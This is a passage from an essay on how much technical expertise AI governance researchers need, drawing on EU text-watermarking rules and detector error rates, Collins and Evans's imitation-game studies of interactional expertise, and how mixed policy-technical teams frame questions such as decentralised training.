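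The Code is a voluntary guide to complying. Companies that don't sign it have the same legal duty and must show in another way that they meet it, as National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* explains. By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories. The 103 that had signed the part on marking included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

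For images, audio and video, the Code generally requires both a watermark and a digitally signed label in the file. Plain text has no place for a label, so it needs only a watermark. Text longer than 200 tokens must have one, although the European Commission concedes that watermarks may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. The law firm Freshfields interprets the threshold as exempting anything shorter. Companies may limit their text detectors to vetted users, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because uncertain results could mislead the public. Someone who had understood the 2023 paper would find little of this surprising.

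Unlike the green list, the companies' methods add no bonus to any word. A model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words, and these methods calculate that number from a secret key and the previous few words. Someone with the key can later check whether the word choices fit it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which belongs to a family of methods going back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Its weak points are much the same as the green list's: short passages, exact facts, code, and text that the model has only proofread.

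OpenAI uses its own watermarking method, textGrain. In October it said it would start marking eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarks "early technologies with significant limitations". The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports the company's test results in *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of marked 400-token passages. Those figures are for subjects like psychology, and the detector did much worse on mathematics. In another test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

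A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% can still be wrong in about one accusation in five. Suppose a school checks 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 50 of them. The detector would catch about 40 of the 50 and also flag about 10 of the 950 that students wrote themselves. An official needs some statistics to see this, but no machine learning. She also needs to know that a correct detection may not mean much, since a student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will hand in marked text. Anthropic applies the mark to translations because Claude chooses every word.

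The mark is also easy to avoid on purpose. The Hungarian news site Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) notes that a user can translate the text into English and back, or have an open model on her own computer rewrite it. A careful reader could have spotted this weakness in the 2023 paper's assumption about attackers.

So Jamie B's example mostly supports him. But one of the two facts he wanted policymakers to learn, that no tried and tested method existed, is now partly out of date. Several large companies now use watermarks, whose reliability depends on the text's length and subject and how much it has been edited. A policymaker who memorised his summary in 2023 would have missed this change, but could have kept up by learning to read the papers.

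### What only practice would add

According to a footnote in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark may be unreliable in six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, if the user changes certain settings from their defaults. Nobody could have predicted this from the green list paper. One of the settings is *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

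Anthropic doesn't say why, but a likely reason is that its method hides the mark in the model's random choices, and the model makes very few of those at a very low temperature. The green list doesn't depend on randomness in this way. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues searched for the most likely sequence of words instead of drawing words at random, detection rose slightly, to 99.6%. Someone who had read only their paper might have told a regulator that less randomness makes a watermark stronger, which could be badly wrong for Anthropic's method.

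A developer who changed the temperature and ran the detector would have found this out quickly. A policy researcher can now find it out too, but only if she thinks to read a customer help page. Somebody would still have to run tests to learn how far detection falls at a given temperature, or whether it falls further in Hungarian than in English, because the page doesn't include those figures.

People also learn through practice which small things spoil a result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention that replacing a line break with a space can change how software splits the next word into tokens, which distorts the count.

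Practical experience matters most to the authorities that enforce the law. Until there are recognised benchmarks, the Code lets companies prove compliance with their own documented tests, which the authorities then review. A company could test its detector on long, chatty passages and leave out mathematics, and its results would look excellent. A careful reader might notice this, but she would struggle to say what the results should have been, and she couldn't check without someone who can run the detector on other texts. The authorities need such a person on hand, though the researcher who proposed the marking duty probably didn't need that skill.

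### What papers leave out

People who learn only from papers see only what authors choose to publish, and authors tend to leave out their failures. Watermarking is better than most subjects here, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues printed examples of passages their test missed and OpenAI released figures that make its own product look fragile. Anthropic's two public explanations, by contrast, list the conditions in which detection may fail but give no detection rates, so a reader can't tell whether its watermark is better or worse than OpenAI's.

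Outsiders also have trouble telling which papers a field takes seriously. Physicists, for example, have ignored work that looks respectable to outsiders. A policymaker who chose the green list paper in 2023 would have studied a method that neither Google nor Anthropic later used for its own models. In this case the mistake would have done little harm, because short texts, fixed wording and paraphrasing cause trouble for both methods. She would have been wrong about temperature, but nearly everything she learned that belongs in a law would still have been right. The same mistake could do much more harm in a subject where the rival methods fail in different ways.

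The objection I find hardest to answer is that a reader may not notice what she has missed. The 3-in-100,000 false alarm rate, for instance, assumes that each token is independent evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when a person repeats a phrase. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name thirty times contains thirty green tokens, and the test may wrongly flag it. They solve the problem by counting each repeated phrase once. A reader who skips that paragraph will take the error rate as a guarantee, whereas someone who built the detector without the correction would see it flag the wrong articles and look for the cause.

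Two papers are just as easy to misread together. The 2023 test caught 98.4% of 200-token passages, while OpenAI's caught about 80% and had a far higher rate of false alarms. These figures can't be compared because the tests used different models, texts and methods. The green list's bonus also changes the model's choice of words in a way that a company may not accept in a product. Nothing in either source would keep a reader from comparing the figures and concluding that the technology got worse.

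The obvious safeguard is to show the draft to someone who would notice a misreading. Jamie B recommends having engineers as friends, but he wants them for their knowledge of life inside AI companies and doesn't mention asking them to check one's reading. His position would be much stronger if they did both, but he would no longer be arguing that reading is enough. His example, watermarking, is also a convenient one because it has public papers and a simple statistical test, whereas the gap in the 2022 chip rule came from a manufacturing trick that officials had no particular reason to look up.

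Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, favours more technical study. When a student asked what a law graduate should learn for the field, he replied that machine learning was important, that he wished he knew more of it, and that he spent much of his study time on it. He recommended taking an introductory computer science class as background and then concentrating on machine learning. He found it hard to imagine learning too much of it, because he thought each further hour of study was worth about as much as the last, whereas Brundage expects diminishing returns.

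Both are giving opinions, and O'Keefe's can support either side. He wanted more machine learning, but he was already working in AI policy without it, and he listed administrative law, national security law and contract law among the subjects he had found useful. He also didn't separate reading about models from building them. He said he never had enough machine learning because the field moves faster than he can follow. That supports reading continually, since a researcher who trained one small model years ago would have the same problem.

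## Learning a technical field by talking with its practitioners

A governance researcher who has never built an AI system can still talk to people who have, to learn what papers leave out. Jamie B advises doing this casually, by having friends who are engineers. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied a far more demanding version for more than twenty years, and Collins has twice taken a test to see whether it works.

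### Fluency without practice

Collins and Evans describe interactional expertise (fluency without practice), contributory expertise (the ability to do the work) and *primary source knowledge*. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) defines the last as what an outsider learns by diligently reading a field's journals without taking part in its social life.

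Technical literacy is mostly knowledge gained from reading primary sources, and reading alone may not show how reliable a paper is. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that nobody can understand what a paper means without knowing its place in the field's social life, because specialists ignore some papers that look like the rest.

Collins developed the idea of interactional expertise from his own fieldwork. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny stretchings of space caused by events such as the collision of two dead stars. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2017), he describes the decade from the mid-1990s when he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could not do a calculation, help with a paper or build any apparatus,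 but he found that he could talk physics with them pretty well over lunch.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints an argument from 2000 that gives an idea of how technical these conversations can get. Barry Barish was the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves with lasers shone along arms four kilometres long. Collins argued that Barish's team should do more basic research on noise before trusting the design. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the required level, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

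Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a way of getting more laser light into the arms. It hadn't, and the full-sized machine would need it. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could bring new kinds of noise. "Of course", said Barish, though he expected only technical noise, which takes dull, hard work to remove, and no fundamental obstacle.

A careful reader of a good book on LIGO could have followed Barish's argument but probably wouldn't have known what to ask next. Collins was drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, but knowing whose doubts to draw on was part of what he had learned. He didn't think the exchange gave him any say in the decision, because Barish had to answer for it and nothing depended on what Collins thought.

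Managers of large technical projects rely on the same kind of knowledge, according to Collins. They generally do none of the daily technical work, but they have to choose between technologies in a way their scientists can respect. Peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact techniques they judge. Collins also sat in on high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, where committees settled technical questions by talking. The members did no calculations there and at most reported the results of other people's.

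Working physicists need interactional expertise too, because they each master only one or two narrow specialties and have to coordinate with colleagues whose jobs they couldn't do. Collins concludes that an outsider is not much worse off than a new recruit, who also practises only one of the field's many specialties. I think this is a little overstated, since someone who has struggled with one delicate instrument may understand other people's struggles better. But his observation about committees seems right, and a lot of governance work resembles what they do. A person who drafts a compute threshold or reviews a company's risk report is mostly choosing between other people's technical claims.

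Collins has put the time needed at "months or years of interaction", which is far more than most people mean by keeping up with the technical side. An ordinary sociologist in the field might manage one or two years of regular contact, while Collins had about ten. Taking classes doesn't count as this kind of contact. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2014) defends the theory against a critic who, in Collins and Evans's view, had confused immersion among researchers with what students learn in a classroom.

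### The two tests

Collins and Evans conjecture that talk alone could, in principle, make someone so fluent in a field that no purely verbal test would tell her apart from a practitioner. They say the conjecture may be wrong and that they offer it partly to provoke experiments. Their main experimental tool is the *imitation game*, in which a member of a group questions another member and a pretender and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence on a parlour game of this kind.

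Collins first took such a test in about 2005. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. The rules banned mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of personal style. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which was his, and two mistook Collins for the physicist.

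Most of the nine judges declined to choose between the two sets of answers, but some web accounts misreport this. The blog post *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* says that seven picked Collins's answers, which would mean that physicists found a sociologist more convincing than a fellow physicist. No judge could confidently identify Collins, which is impressive, but the two sets of answers may still have differed in quality. A test with more judges, each required to choose, might have detected a difference.

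*A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) reports that Evans also took the test and failed. He knew a lot about gravitational-wave physics but had not spent time among the physicists. This suggests that immersion made the difference between him and Collins, though the comparison involves only two people. Alan Sokal, a physicist and longtime critic of the sociology of science, was struck by Collins's skill. But he thought such understanding would not be enough for more ambitious sociological research, according to a comment Collins later quoted.

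By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year, and he arranged a more elaborate test to find out how much expertise he had lost. A physicist at Cardiff University wrote eight new questions. One was about how a tenfold increase in laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Another was about how a planned detector, the Einstein Telescope, would benefit from being underground and very cold.

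Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work on the subject. That made 72 answers, which the markers received in random order. They gave each one between 1 point ("does not know GW physics") and 4 ("knows GW physics"), so a person's total could be anything from 8 to 32. These are the average totals:

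| Who answered | Marked by 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 informed social scientists | Marked by 2 ordinary social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 physicists from nearby fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins two points below their colleagues, or a quarter of a point per question. Collins gives only the average for the three physicists, so he may have scored higher than one of them or lower than all three.

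### Physicists next door

The astronomers and astrophysicists scored 19, barely more than the social scientists. That is about 2.4 points per answer, not far above 2, the grade labelled "unconvincing". The best of them, an experimental astronomer, told Collins that the knowledge came from hearing seminars by gravitational-wave physicists over the years, reading papers while serving on review and policy committees, and reading popular articles.

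A conscientious policy researcher learns about AI in much the same way, so the result suggests that reading and the occasional seminar won't give her a specialist's grasp of detail. Hands-on experience in a neighbouring field may not be enough either. These physicists had contributory expertise in such a field, and it helped them very little. An engineer who has spent five years on recommendation algorithms may be in the same position when a legislator asks about evaluations for biological risk.

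This evidence is limited because the group had only three people and the questions covered the fine points of one specialty. The test also didn't measure how fast anyone could learn. Given a month to prepare, the astronomers would surely have improved more than the social scientists, because they already had the mathematics and laboratory habits. Branches of machine learning may also have more in common than optical astronomy and gravitational-wave detection do.

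### Who could tell the answers apart

The ordinary social scientists gave everyone scores between 17 and 20, with Collins highest, and couldn't distinguish the specialists from their own informed colleagues. Collins concludes that the public are very easy to fool, because all experts look the same to them. If legislators are in the same position, they would understandably rely on credentials.

Collins later asked two physicists from a university that did little work on gravitational waves to mark the same answers. One gave every group between 17 and 19. The other gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins found this puzzling and suspected that the second marker was responding to style. He may be right, but he has no firm explanation, and this is the only set of marks in which someone clearly separated him from the specialists.

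Collins makes too little of how the informed social scientists marked the answers. They gave the specialists and Collins 27 each, the nearby physicists 23 and the social scientists 20, close to the order the specialists produced. Yet people with their background had scored only 17 when they answered the questions themselves. It seems to be easier to recognise a good answer than to give one, and much governance work consists of recognising good answers. This is only a hint, because there were just two markers, and they knew Collins's work and perhaps his way of writing. If it held up in a larger test, it would be good news for researchers who know a technical field slightly but aren't fluent in it.

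### How the knowledge went out of date

Collins thinks his score of 25 understates how much he had lost. He found better evidence in his own marking, where he had given the specialists only 23. When he checked the low marks, he found that some were for good answers he had failed to understand.

The clearest case was the question about going underground. Anything that moves near a detector exerts a very slight gravitational pull on its mirrors. Collins had learned that the main source of this pull was the air, whose density changes with the wind, and that a shallow tunnel would solve the problem. He therefore marked the physicists down for leaving this out. After many inquiries he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier, but that physicists had since changed their minds. They now thought the effect of the air was small and worried about tiny seismic ripples in the ground,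 which a detector would have to go much deeper to escape.

He did not feel out of date. He thought he was right and the physicists were wrong, and he learned otherwise only because he had set up a test and checked it. A policy researcher who spent two good years among engineers and then moved to a ministry would have no such test to show that their knowledge was out of date.

Collins says a short conversation or a few emails would have fixed technical gaps of this kind. He found it much harder to replace his knowledge of the people. When LIGO made the first detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, he kept 104 emails from the first two days. They came from 45 writers, of whom he roughly knew 20. A few years earlier, he would have known about 40. He could follow the words but often couldn't tell how seriously to take them, because he didn't know who was cautious, who was stubborn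 and who had a theory to protect.

Practitioners can fall behind too. Collins and Evans cite two distinguished scientists who contributed to South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. The scientists' expertise was real but outdated, and Collins and Evans think such people should sometimes be kept out of a technical debate.

### The paper that nobody read

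The physicist Joe Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with metal bars, starting the controversy that Collins came to study in 1972. In 1996 Weber and a co-author published a paper claiming that his old signals coincided with gamma-ray bursts, flashes of high-energy radiation from space. Collins asked the specialists what they made of it and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so far that they didn't think the paper was worth reading.

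An outsider could not have learned this from the paper itself. It had appeared in a physics journal and, as Collins describes it, looked like a potential Nobel Prize-winning discovery. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues tested it on the software that the main online archive of physics papers uses to screen submissions, and it passed without trouble. Collins calls the skill the outsider lacks *domain-specific discrimination*, the ability of technical experts to judge one another. He and Evans hold that interactional expertise in a field requires at least being able to tell which papers its practitioners believe.

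In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that, according to his new theory, bars were so sensitive that the far more expensive laser detectors were a waste of money. Specialists ignored the claim, but a congressional aide had no obvious way of knowing whether to do the same. Collins argues that decision-makers in a democracy have to go by the opinion of mainstream scientific institutions. That works if a field has a settled mainstream, but it helps less on questions that still divide specialists, as many questions about AI risk do. In Weber's case, the mainstream was also the party that wanted the money.

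But nobody needs ten years of immersion to learn that specialists disregard a particular paper. Collins found out by asking. Years of contact let a person know this about hundreds of papers without asking, and sense when something is wrong with a claim that looks respectable. A researcher with less time can get part of the benefit by asking several specialists, preferably from rival groups, whether they believe a result before she bases a recommendation on it.

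### Is practice necessary?

Critics of Collins and Evans have mostly objected that people can't really understand a practice they have never taken part in. If the critics are right about machine learning, governance researchers need hands-on experience, because conversation would give them only an imitation of understanding.

The philosopher Evan Selinger has pressed this point since *On interactional expertise* (Selinger and Mix, 2004), which argued that Collins misunderstood the part the body plays in knowledge. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger challenged Collins to show how a being without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had proved less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but replied that Selinger's argument requires only a very minimal body. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher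 known for arguing that computers can't be intelligent without bodies, thought that each had a point but that full understanding takes bodily engagement. Schilhab adds, in *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise*, that competent use of language itself draws on experience of the real world, so no one learns only by talking.

Collins and Evans answer that a group has to play tennis to create a language of tennis, but an individual who has never held a racket can learn that language from players and come to understand the game.

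The outcome of this debate matters little for governance researchers, because they have bodies and use computers, and often chatbots, every day. It would be more useful for them to know how much they miss if they have never trained or tested a model. Two other critics, Ribeiro and Lima, come closer to that question. Ribeiro took his doctorate under Collins and Evans and later worked with Dreyfus. In 2016 he and Lima argued that the kind of contact a person has with a practice determines how well she can understand it. They distinguished hearing about the work, being physically near it while others do it, and doing it. They drew on the experiences of industrial trainees and translators, who found that getting close to the work helped them. Collins himself had toured all the detectors, and Ribeiro and Lima pointed out that nobody had produced an example of interactional expertise gained from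 talk alone.

Collins and Evans (2016) replied in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that the critics had confused an efficient way of learning with a necessary one. Seeing their future workplace naturally helped the trainees, who were preparing to do the work, but nobody had tested whether longer and more intensive conversation would have taught them the language equally well. A visitor touring a detector sees long concrete covers, steel tubes and screens full of displays, most of which Collins doesn't understand. Collins's visits mattered because they brought him close to people who would talk to him.

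They also describe a Japanese detector with unexplained noise, which many physicists blamed on stray light bouncing off the inside of its tube. Collins's host in Tokyo told him this was wrong, because one could knock or shake the tube without changing the output. At a later conference, Collins repeated this to LIGO's project manager, who had believed the stray-light explanation, and the manager changed his mind. Collins can't remember whether he ever shook the tube himself, and he argues that it makes no difference. The project manager certainly hadn't, and he understood the point at once.

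The story is persuasive about that one fact. But a single sentence was probably enough for the manager because he had spent years around such instruments. The story shows that practitioners can learn from conversation, which few people would deny.

Collins and Evans's best evidence comes from imitation games in which blind participants passed as sighted more often than sighted participants passed as blind, by 86% to 13%. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk with blind people. In one game, the judge asked how accurately a person could see whether a tennis ball had touched the line. The blind participant answered that a player usually isn't standing in line with it, and that even a line judge couldn't see a one-millimetre gap. The blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood, so they weren't recalling tennis matches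 they had watched.

A separate team has since found support for the idea that people pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by immersion in it. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe crossing a street, once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then judged the descriptions one at a time. Arsal and colleagues also noticed that some participants in the earlier experiment had played several roles, but its analysis treated every result as independent, so the 86% and 13% are less precise than they look.

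It seems fair to conclude that people can understand a good deal of what they have never done. But the evidence from blindness doesn't show how much a lawyer could learn about training runs in two years, because it concerns ordinary life and people immersed in it since childhood. Collins and Evans also concede that a fieldworker who had the chance to work alongside the people she studied would be a fool not to take it. In practice this concession matters most, because a governance researcher has limited time. If a month of helping to run evaluations teaches her as much as six months of conversation about them, she should do it, even though it isn't strictly necessary. Nobody in this debate has measured how quickly people learn by each route.

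### Is the bar too high?

Plaisance and Kennedy make the opposite complaint. They accept that immersion matters but think Collins and Evans define interactional expertise too narrowly by putting so much weight on passing for a practitioner. Their example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and got drug trials changed. Researchers had assumed they must show a drug was safe before patients could take it. The activists answered that for people with a fatal illness and no treatment, a risky drug might be less harmful than none. The activists might well have failed an imitation game, since they sounded like critics of medicine rather than doctors. Plaisance and Kennedy would count anyone who can speak the language and "interact interestingly" with practitioners as an interactional expert, and they say such people contribute because they see things differently.

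Collins and Evans reply that they never made the game a requirement. Most of their experiments compare groups, not individuals, and they admit that Collins's own test was workable only with banned questions and edited answers. But they worry that a looser definition would produce "interactional expertise lite", which anyone with strong views could claim. They mention parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents were deeply engaged and had read a lot, but they couldn't tell which papers medical researchers took seriously. To exclude such cases, Collins and Evans suggest asking how long a person has spent among the specialists and whether she knows, without being told, which publications are credible.

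For governance researchers, I think both sides are partly right. A lawyer who talks to engineers is valuable because she notices things they don't, such as the word "and" in a chip rule, and it would be a waste to judge her by how much she sounds like them. But that doesn't mean she can reliably judge whether an evaluation was any good. Selinger and Mix complained that Collins's category treats activists, journalists, sociologists and science administrators as equals in knowledge. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* gives the level below fluency a useful name, "interactional competence". It describes humanities scholars who join laboratories for a time as conversational and knowledgeable enough to ask useful questions, without being experts. Many governance researchers with good technical contacts are probably at this level, which is respectable as long as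 they don't mistake it for fluency.

### How far this applies to machine learning

There is little direct evidence that an outsider can acquire a specialist's judgment by talking with specialists. It comes from one man, whom physicists judged twice in a field he had followed for more than thirty years. A similar test would be fairly easy to run in AI governance. A few people who build evaluations could write eight questions for policy researchers, engineers from other branches of machine learning and fellow evaluation builders to answer. Other evaluation builders could then mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

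Because mathematics was banned, Collins avoided the part of physics that he couldn't do. This limitation matters less for policy than it might seem, since he saw little calculating on expert committees. But governance researchers sometimes have to calculate things for themselves, and conversation won't teach them how. For example, they may need to work out how many of a watermark detector's positive results will be false, or whether a chip falls under a threshold. Someone who can discuss error rates fluently but can't calculate one may sound more reliable than she is. These calculations need only some algebra and statistics, which she can learn from a textbook.

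Machine learning is also made up of many fields. Collins describes any large area of expertise as groups within groups, each with its own way of talking, and the astronomers' marks suggest that fluency in one group's language may help little with another's. A researcher who has spent two years with evaluators could be a novice among chip designers or people who secure model weights. She will have to decide which group's language she needs most and ask for help with the rest.

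Her knowledge would probably also go stale faster. The change that Collins missed took about ten years. At the rate Lennart Heim measured, training compute would grow about a millionfold in that time. What people knew about text watermarks in 2023 is already partly out of date. Some knowledge lasts longer, such as why a badly designed test gives flattering results. But an engineer who left a company several years ago has the same problem as a researcher who once spent a lot of time with engineers, and both need to keep up their contacts.

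Company secrecy may be the greatest obstacle to learning this way. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) lists what a newcomer needs besides ability and enthusiasm. The group must have a rich language for its work and be willing to let her join its social life, and she must have the means to stay for a long time and be able to leave unharmed. Machine learning has such a language. The gravitational-wave physicists welcomed Collins, arguing with him over dinner and letting him read their internal email, but an AI company has good commercial reasons not to be this open with someone from a think tank.

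Practitioners may still withhold information from researchers they allow to visit. In the 1970s Collins studied scientists who were building a new kind of laser. Some felt obliged to show competitors their working machines but were very careful about what they said. A policy researcher on a tour of an AI company should expect the same treatment.

A governance researcher can get much closer to academics, people who work on open models and outside testing organisations than to staff at AI companies. She could become fluent in evaluation or the published side of training by talking with them, but she would know only what her contacts felt free to tell her about the rest. Collins and colleagues warn that a little superficial conversation can leave an investigator believing she understands a group well enough to speak for it with authority. A job at a company would immerse her in the field, but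 she might have to sign an agreement that stopped her from using much of what she learned there.

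## Working with technical colleagues in mixed teams

A governance researcher can't become fluent in every technical subject she writes about, but she can work with people who are. A *mixed team* is a research group in which people with technical training and people with policy training work on the same question. How much she still has to know herself depends on how closely the technical people are involved. There are four common arrangements:

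- A *staff member* with technical training belongs to the team and works on the question from start to finish.
- An *outside co-author* has a job elsewhere but helps to write the paper and answers for its conclusions.
- A *contracted expert* answers, for a fee, a question that the team has written down.
- A *reviewer* reads the finished draft and comments on it.

### One question, from framing to checking

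Suppose a team wants to know how well decentralised training will work, which means training one model on chips at several sites, joined by ordinary network links, instead of in one data centre. Regulators care because large training runs are easier to notice in large buildings.

A team asking whether distributed training "works well" first has to decide what it wants to know. The 
question could be whether a company can link two of its own data centres, whether volunteers can train a decent small model on their home computers, or whether somebody can train a model above a legal threshold at sites too small for anyone to notice. Only the last would undermine the threshold. A technical colleague on staff takes part in that discussion, while a contracted expert usually arrives after it and may give an excellent answer about volunteers when the team needed to know about evasion.

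Next the team has to set the scope. Suppose it picks the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so one chip does about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. Reaching the threshold in a year would take about 800 chips. If they were spread over 50 sites, each would need 16 chips, or two ordinary servers in a back room. A policy researcher could do this calculation herself and find the result alarming.

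An engineer would ask how big the model is. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,600 gigabytes. A site with sixteen H100s has 1,280 gigabytes, so it can't hold the model. The team could assume bigger sites, but those are easier to find. It could assume a smaller model, but that may not be the kind the law is meant to cover. Or it could assume that the sites split the model between them, which requires much more network traffic. A lawyer should help make this choice, but she would need an engineer to tell her about it.

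The analysis is the part that an outsider can most easily do alone, because by this stage the question is clear enough to put in a contract. For example, when several sites train a model with 100 billion parameters together, they have to combine what they have learned. At two bytes per parameter, sending one copy of the model means moving 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites combine their results after every step, the chips sit idle about 94% of the time. If each site trains alone for 500 steps first, the transfer adds only about 3% to the training time, but the copies drift apart and the merged model may be worse than one trained in a single place. Somebody has to run experiments on smaller models to find out how much worse, and then judge whether the results will hold for larger ones.

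Suppose the expert reports that decentralised training would take 20% more compute to reach the same quality. An engineer might well call that inefficient, since a company would want to avoid using the extra chips. A lawyer who reads "inefficient" may tell a legislature that the threat is remote. But somebody evading a law would gladly run 960 chips instead of 800. An outside co-author who reads only the technical chapter won't catch the lawyer's mistake, because it is in the policy chapter.

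A technical reviewer brought in at the end of a project can catch a wrong number or an outdated assumption about network speed. She is badly placed to say that the team should have asked about a different kind of evader, because the launch is already scheduled by then. But she may notice assumptions that a technical staff member overlooks because he helped choose them. The staff member may also have the wrong specialty. A small think tank's only engineer might know evaluations well but very little about networks, and colleagues who can't tell the difference will ask that engineer about networks anyway.

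### Questions that cannot be handed over

To hand over a question, a team has to write it so that someone who doesn't share the team's purposes can answer it. In a set of hiring interviews, people who do technical work for AI governance gave a question about decentralised training as an example. A usable version of that question has to specify the size of the model, the size of the sites and the acceptable loss of quality. Choosing these sensibly takes technical knowledge, so the team needs an engineer's help to write the question before handing it over.

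The expert, in turn, doesn't know which answers would change the recommendation. She might spend a month finding out whether the extra compute is 15% or 20%, when any figure below 100% would lead the team to the same conclusion. Neither side can give the other a complete list of what matters, because each finding changes the list. For example, nobody had a reason to mention memory until the arithmetic suggested sites with 16 chips.

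Good contractors query bad instructions, and a team can pay for a few days of joint scoping before it agrees the main contract. But a contractor who spends those days arguing about the purpose of the work has become a temporary member of the team. A team that relies on this arrangement therefore seems to accept that it needs a technical member, though meeting that need can be cheap. It doesn't require a permanent post, and an outside co-author who joins a weekly call could do the same job.

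Many other questions are well defined from the start. Whether a particular chip exceeds a limit in the export rules is a calculation, and a team can safely give it to someone else. The hard part is telling these questions apart from the ones that still need defining. The officials who drafted the October 2022 chip rule didn't see how fast Nvidia could alter a chip as an open question, so they didn't ask anyone about it.

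This shows that somebody with technical knowledge must be present while the wording can still change, and that the lawyer must understand enough to see why the memory limit affects her recommendation. It doesn't show that she has to train models, and technical literacy is probably enough for that understanding.

### Working without a common language

The historian of science Peter Galison studied how physicists from different traditions worked with one another, and with engineers, on particle detectors and radar. He called the places where they cooperated *trading zones*, after anthropologists' accounts of peoples who trade without sharing a language or a culture. Two groups can agree on the terms of an exchange even if the goods mean different things to each. Over time they may develop a simple contact language, which sometimes grows into a full one. Physicists and engineers building radar,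 for example, came to share the idea of an "equivalent circuit", which the physicists wrote in the symbols of field theory and the engineers treated as an addition to their radio toolkit.

A training compute threshold can also mean different things to engineers and lawyers. An engineer treats a FLOP count as a rough planning figure that could easily be off by a fifth, while a lawyer treats it as the line that decides who has legal duties. They can draft a law together without noticing the difference until a company close to the threshold asks whether compute from a failed training run counts toward it.

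A trading zone doesn't always prevent such mistakes. When MRI scanners were new, surgeons mistook a false mark for a lesion. An engineer familiar with the machine would have recognised that the way the surgeons were using it had produced the mark. It took someone who knew both physics and surgery to see how each group was reading the image and to work out a better procedure. Historians tend to pick collaborations that eventually succeeded, so these cases show how cooperation can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

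Management researchers have compared larger numbers of teams. In *Comparing alternative conceptualizations of functional diversity in management teams*, Bunderson and Sutcliffe (2002) separated two meanings of team diversity. One is variety among specialists, such as a marketer, an accountant and an engineer who have each stayed in their own field. The other is breadth within each person, such as an engineer who has also worked in marketing.

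Variety and breadth can both be measured with an index equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each field. The shares are of the team's members for variety and of each member's career for breadth. Four specialists from four different fields score 0.75 for variety and 0 for breadth. A team of two lawyers and two engineers, each of whom has spent 60% of their career in their own field and 40% in the other, scores only 0.5 for variety but 0.48 for breadth.

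In a sample of teams that ran business units, Bunderson and Sutcliffe found that teams whose members each had broader experience shared more information, and that their units performed better. Variety among specialists was associated with less information sharing and worse performance. If the same holds in AI governance, a think tank would do better to give its lawyers some months among engineers, and its engineers some months in a ministry, than to hire one expert of each kind and rely on them to share what they know.

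That is a big "if", because these teams managed businesses rather than doing research, and companies may give the widest experience to the managers they already think most able. Other studies of functional diversity have often contradicted one another. Some governance papers also depend on knowing how a network behaves at 10 gigabits a second, which people running a business unit don't usually need to know. Breadth helps people exchange what they know, but a team writing such a paper still needs someone with that technical knowledge.

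A lone specialist may also have trouble being heard. Bunderson, in *Team member functional background and involvement in management teams*, argues that people are more involved in a team's work and decisions when their background gives them expertise the team values, and also when it is similar to their teammates' backgrounds. The only engineer among eight lawyers has valued expertise but not a similar background. Bunderson adds that involvement in decisions depends heavily on how concentrated power is in the team. A director who wants to hear about the memory limit in time should probably invite the engineer to the meeting where the team chooses its question.

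### Two experts who disagree

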